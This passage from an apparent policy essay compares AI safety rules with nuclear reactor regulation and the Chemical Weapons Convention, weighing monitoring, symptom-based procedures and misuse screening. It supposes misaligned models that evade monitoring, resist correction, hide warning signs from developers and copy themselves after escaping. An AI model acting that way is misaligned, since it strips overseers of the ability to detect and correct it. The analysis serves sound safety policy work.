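Misuse of AI has no comparable bottleneck. A model might help one person design a poison and another defraud pensioners, and each harm would happen outside the developer's systems and by a different route. Loss of control is a closer match, because an AI system acting against its developer's wishes has to evade monitoring, resist correction, or both. Meta's decision to protect its ability to evaluate and monitor models is therefore reasonably comparable to protecting core cooling, but it covers only part of the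 danger.

Engineers also know why a reactor behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues, who compare five industries including nuclear power, point out that AI developers fit a model's internal structure to data and have no complete blueprint derived from first principles. Nobody can calculate how much monitoring a new model needs the way nuclear engineers can calculate how much water a hot core needs, so any AI version of the NRC's rule would have to rely more on testing and generous margins.

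Symptom-based procedures also depend on accurate readings. A gauge can break or, like the light at Three Mile Island, measure the wrong thing. A misaligned model adds a risk that reactors don't pose, because it might deliberately hide the signs its developer is watching for. The procedures should still work for models that don't conceal their behaviour, and an operator can stop an agent that connects to an unauthorised server without first working out its motive. They are least reliable against the deceptive, highly capable models that worry Mowshowitz.

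A reactor's fuel produces less heat the longer the reactor has been shut down, so keeping the fuel cool gradually becomes easier, and the NRC lifts its requirements in stages as the fuel at a closed plant cools. An escaped AI model that can copy itself, by contrast, might become harder to stop with each hour. If so, plans that rely on outside help, as the NRC's do, would have to work much faster.

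### Which parts of the Convention fit AI

The general purpose criterion places very little burden on honest chemical companies. They intend to make paint or medicine, so a ban on poisons intended for killing doesn't stop them. This is a large advantage over the general limits that OpenAI and Amodei proposed, which would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

But the advantage depends on human intent, which is harder to use with AI. A country that stores 50 tonnes of nerve agent has chosen to do so, and the quantity is good evidence of its purpose. An AI developer usually has a permitted purpose, while the harmful purpose belongs to one of its millions of users and may not exist until long after the release. A law that banned AI intended for mass harm would cover that user, but it wouldn't specify which safeguards the developer should build. It also wouldn't cover a misaligned model,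 which could cause harm that no person intended.

The rule about types and quantities may be easier to adapt. A developer could check whether a customer's use fits the stated purpose. Thousands of detailed questions about making viruses spread more easily would fit some medical research, but not running a restaurant website. The developer could restrict a customer whose questions didn't fit without knowing exactly what they planned. It would still need to recognise the questions as dangerous, which is much easier in biology than in a field where nobody has yet seen a disaster.

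Routine inspection also relies on the fact that making tonnes of a chemical takes a factory, raw materials and storage tanks. Training a leading model takes large data centres, which is one reason compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers. But a thief can copy the finished weights without using up any material, so inspectors who counted every authorised copy might still miss a stolen one.

The Convention and the NRC's rule both leave the cause open but are specific about the harm. The Convention defines a toxic chemical by its ability to kill, incapacitate or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, and the NRC's rule is meant to keep radioactive material contained. Both are closer to defending against a capability class than to Pachocki's perplexity limit, which would apply before anyone knew what a more capable model might do. A developer that followed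 their example would stop requiring a detailed scenario but would still have to say what it was trying to protect.
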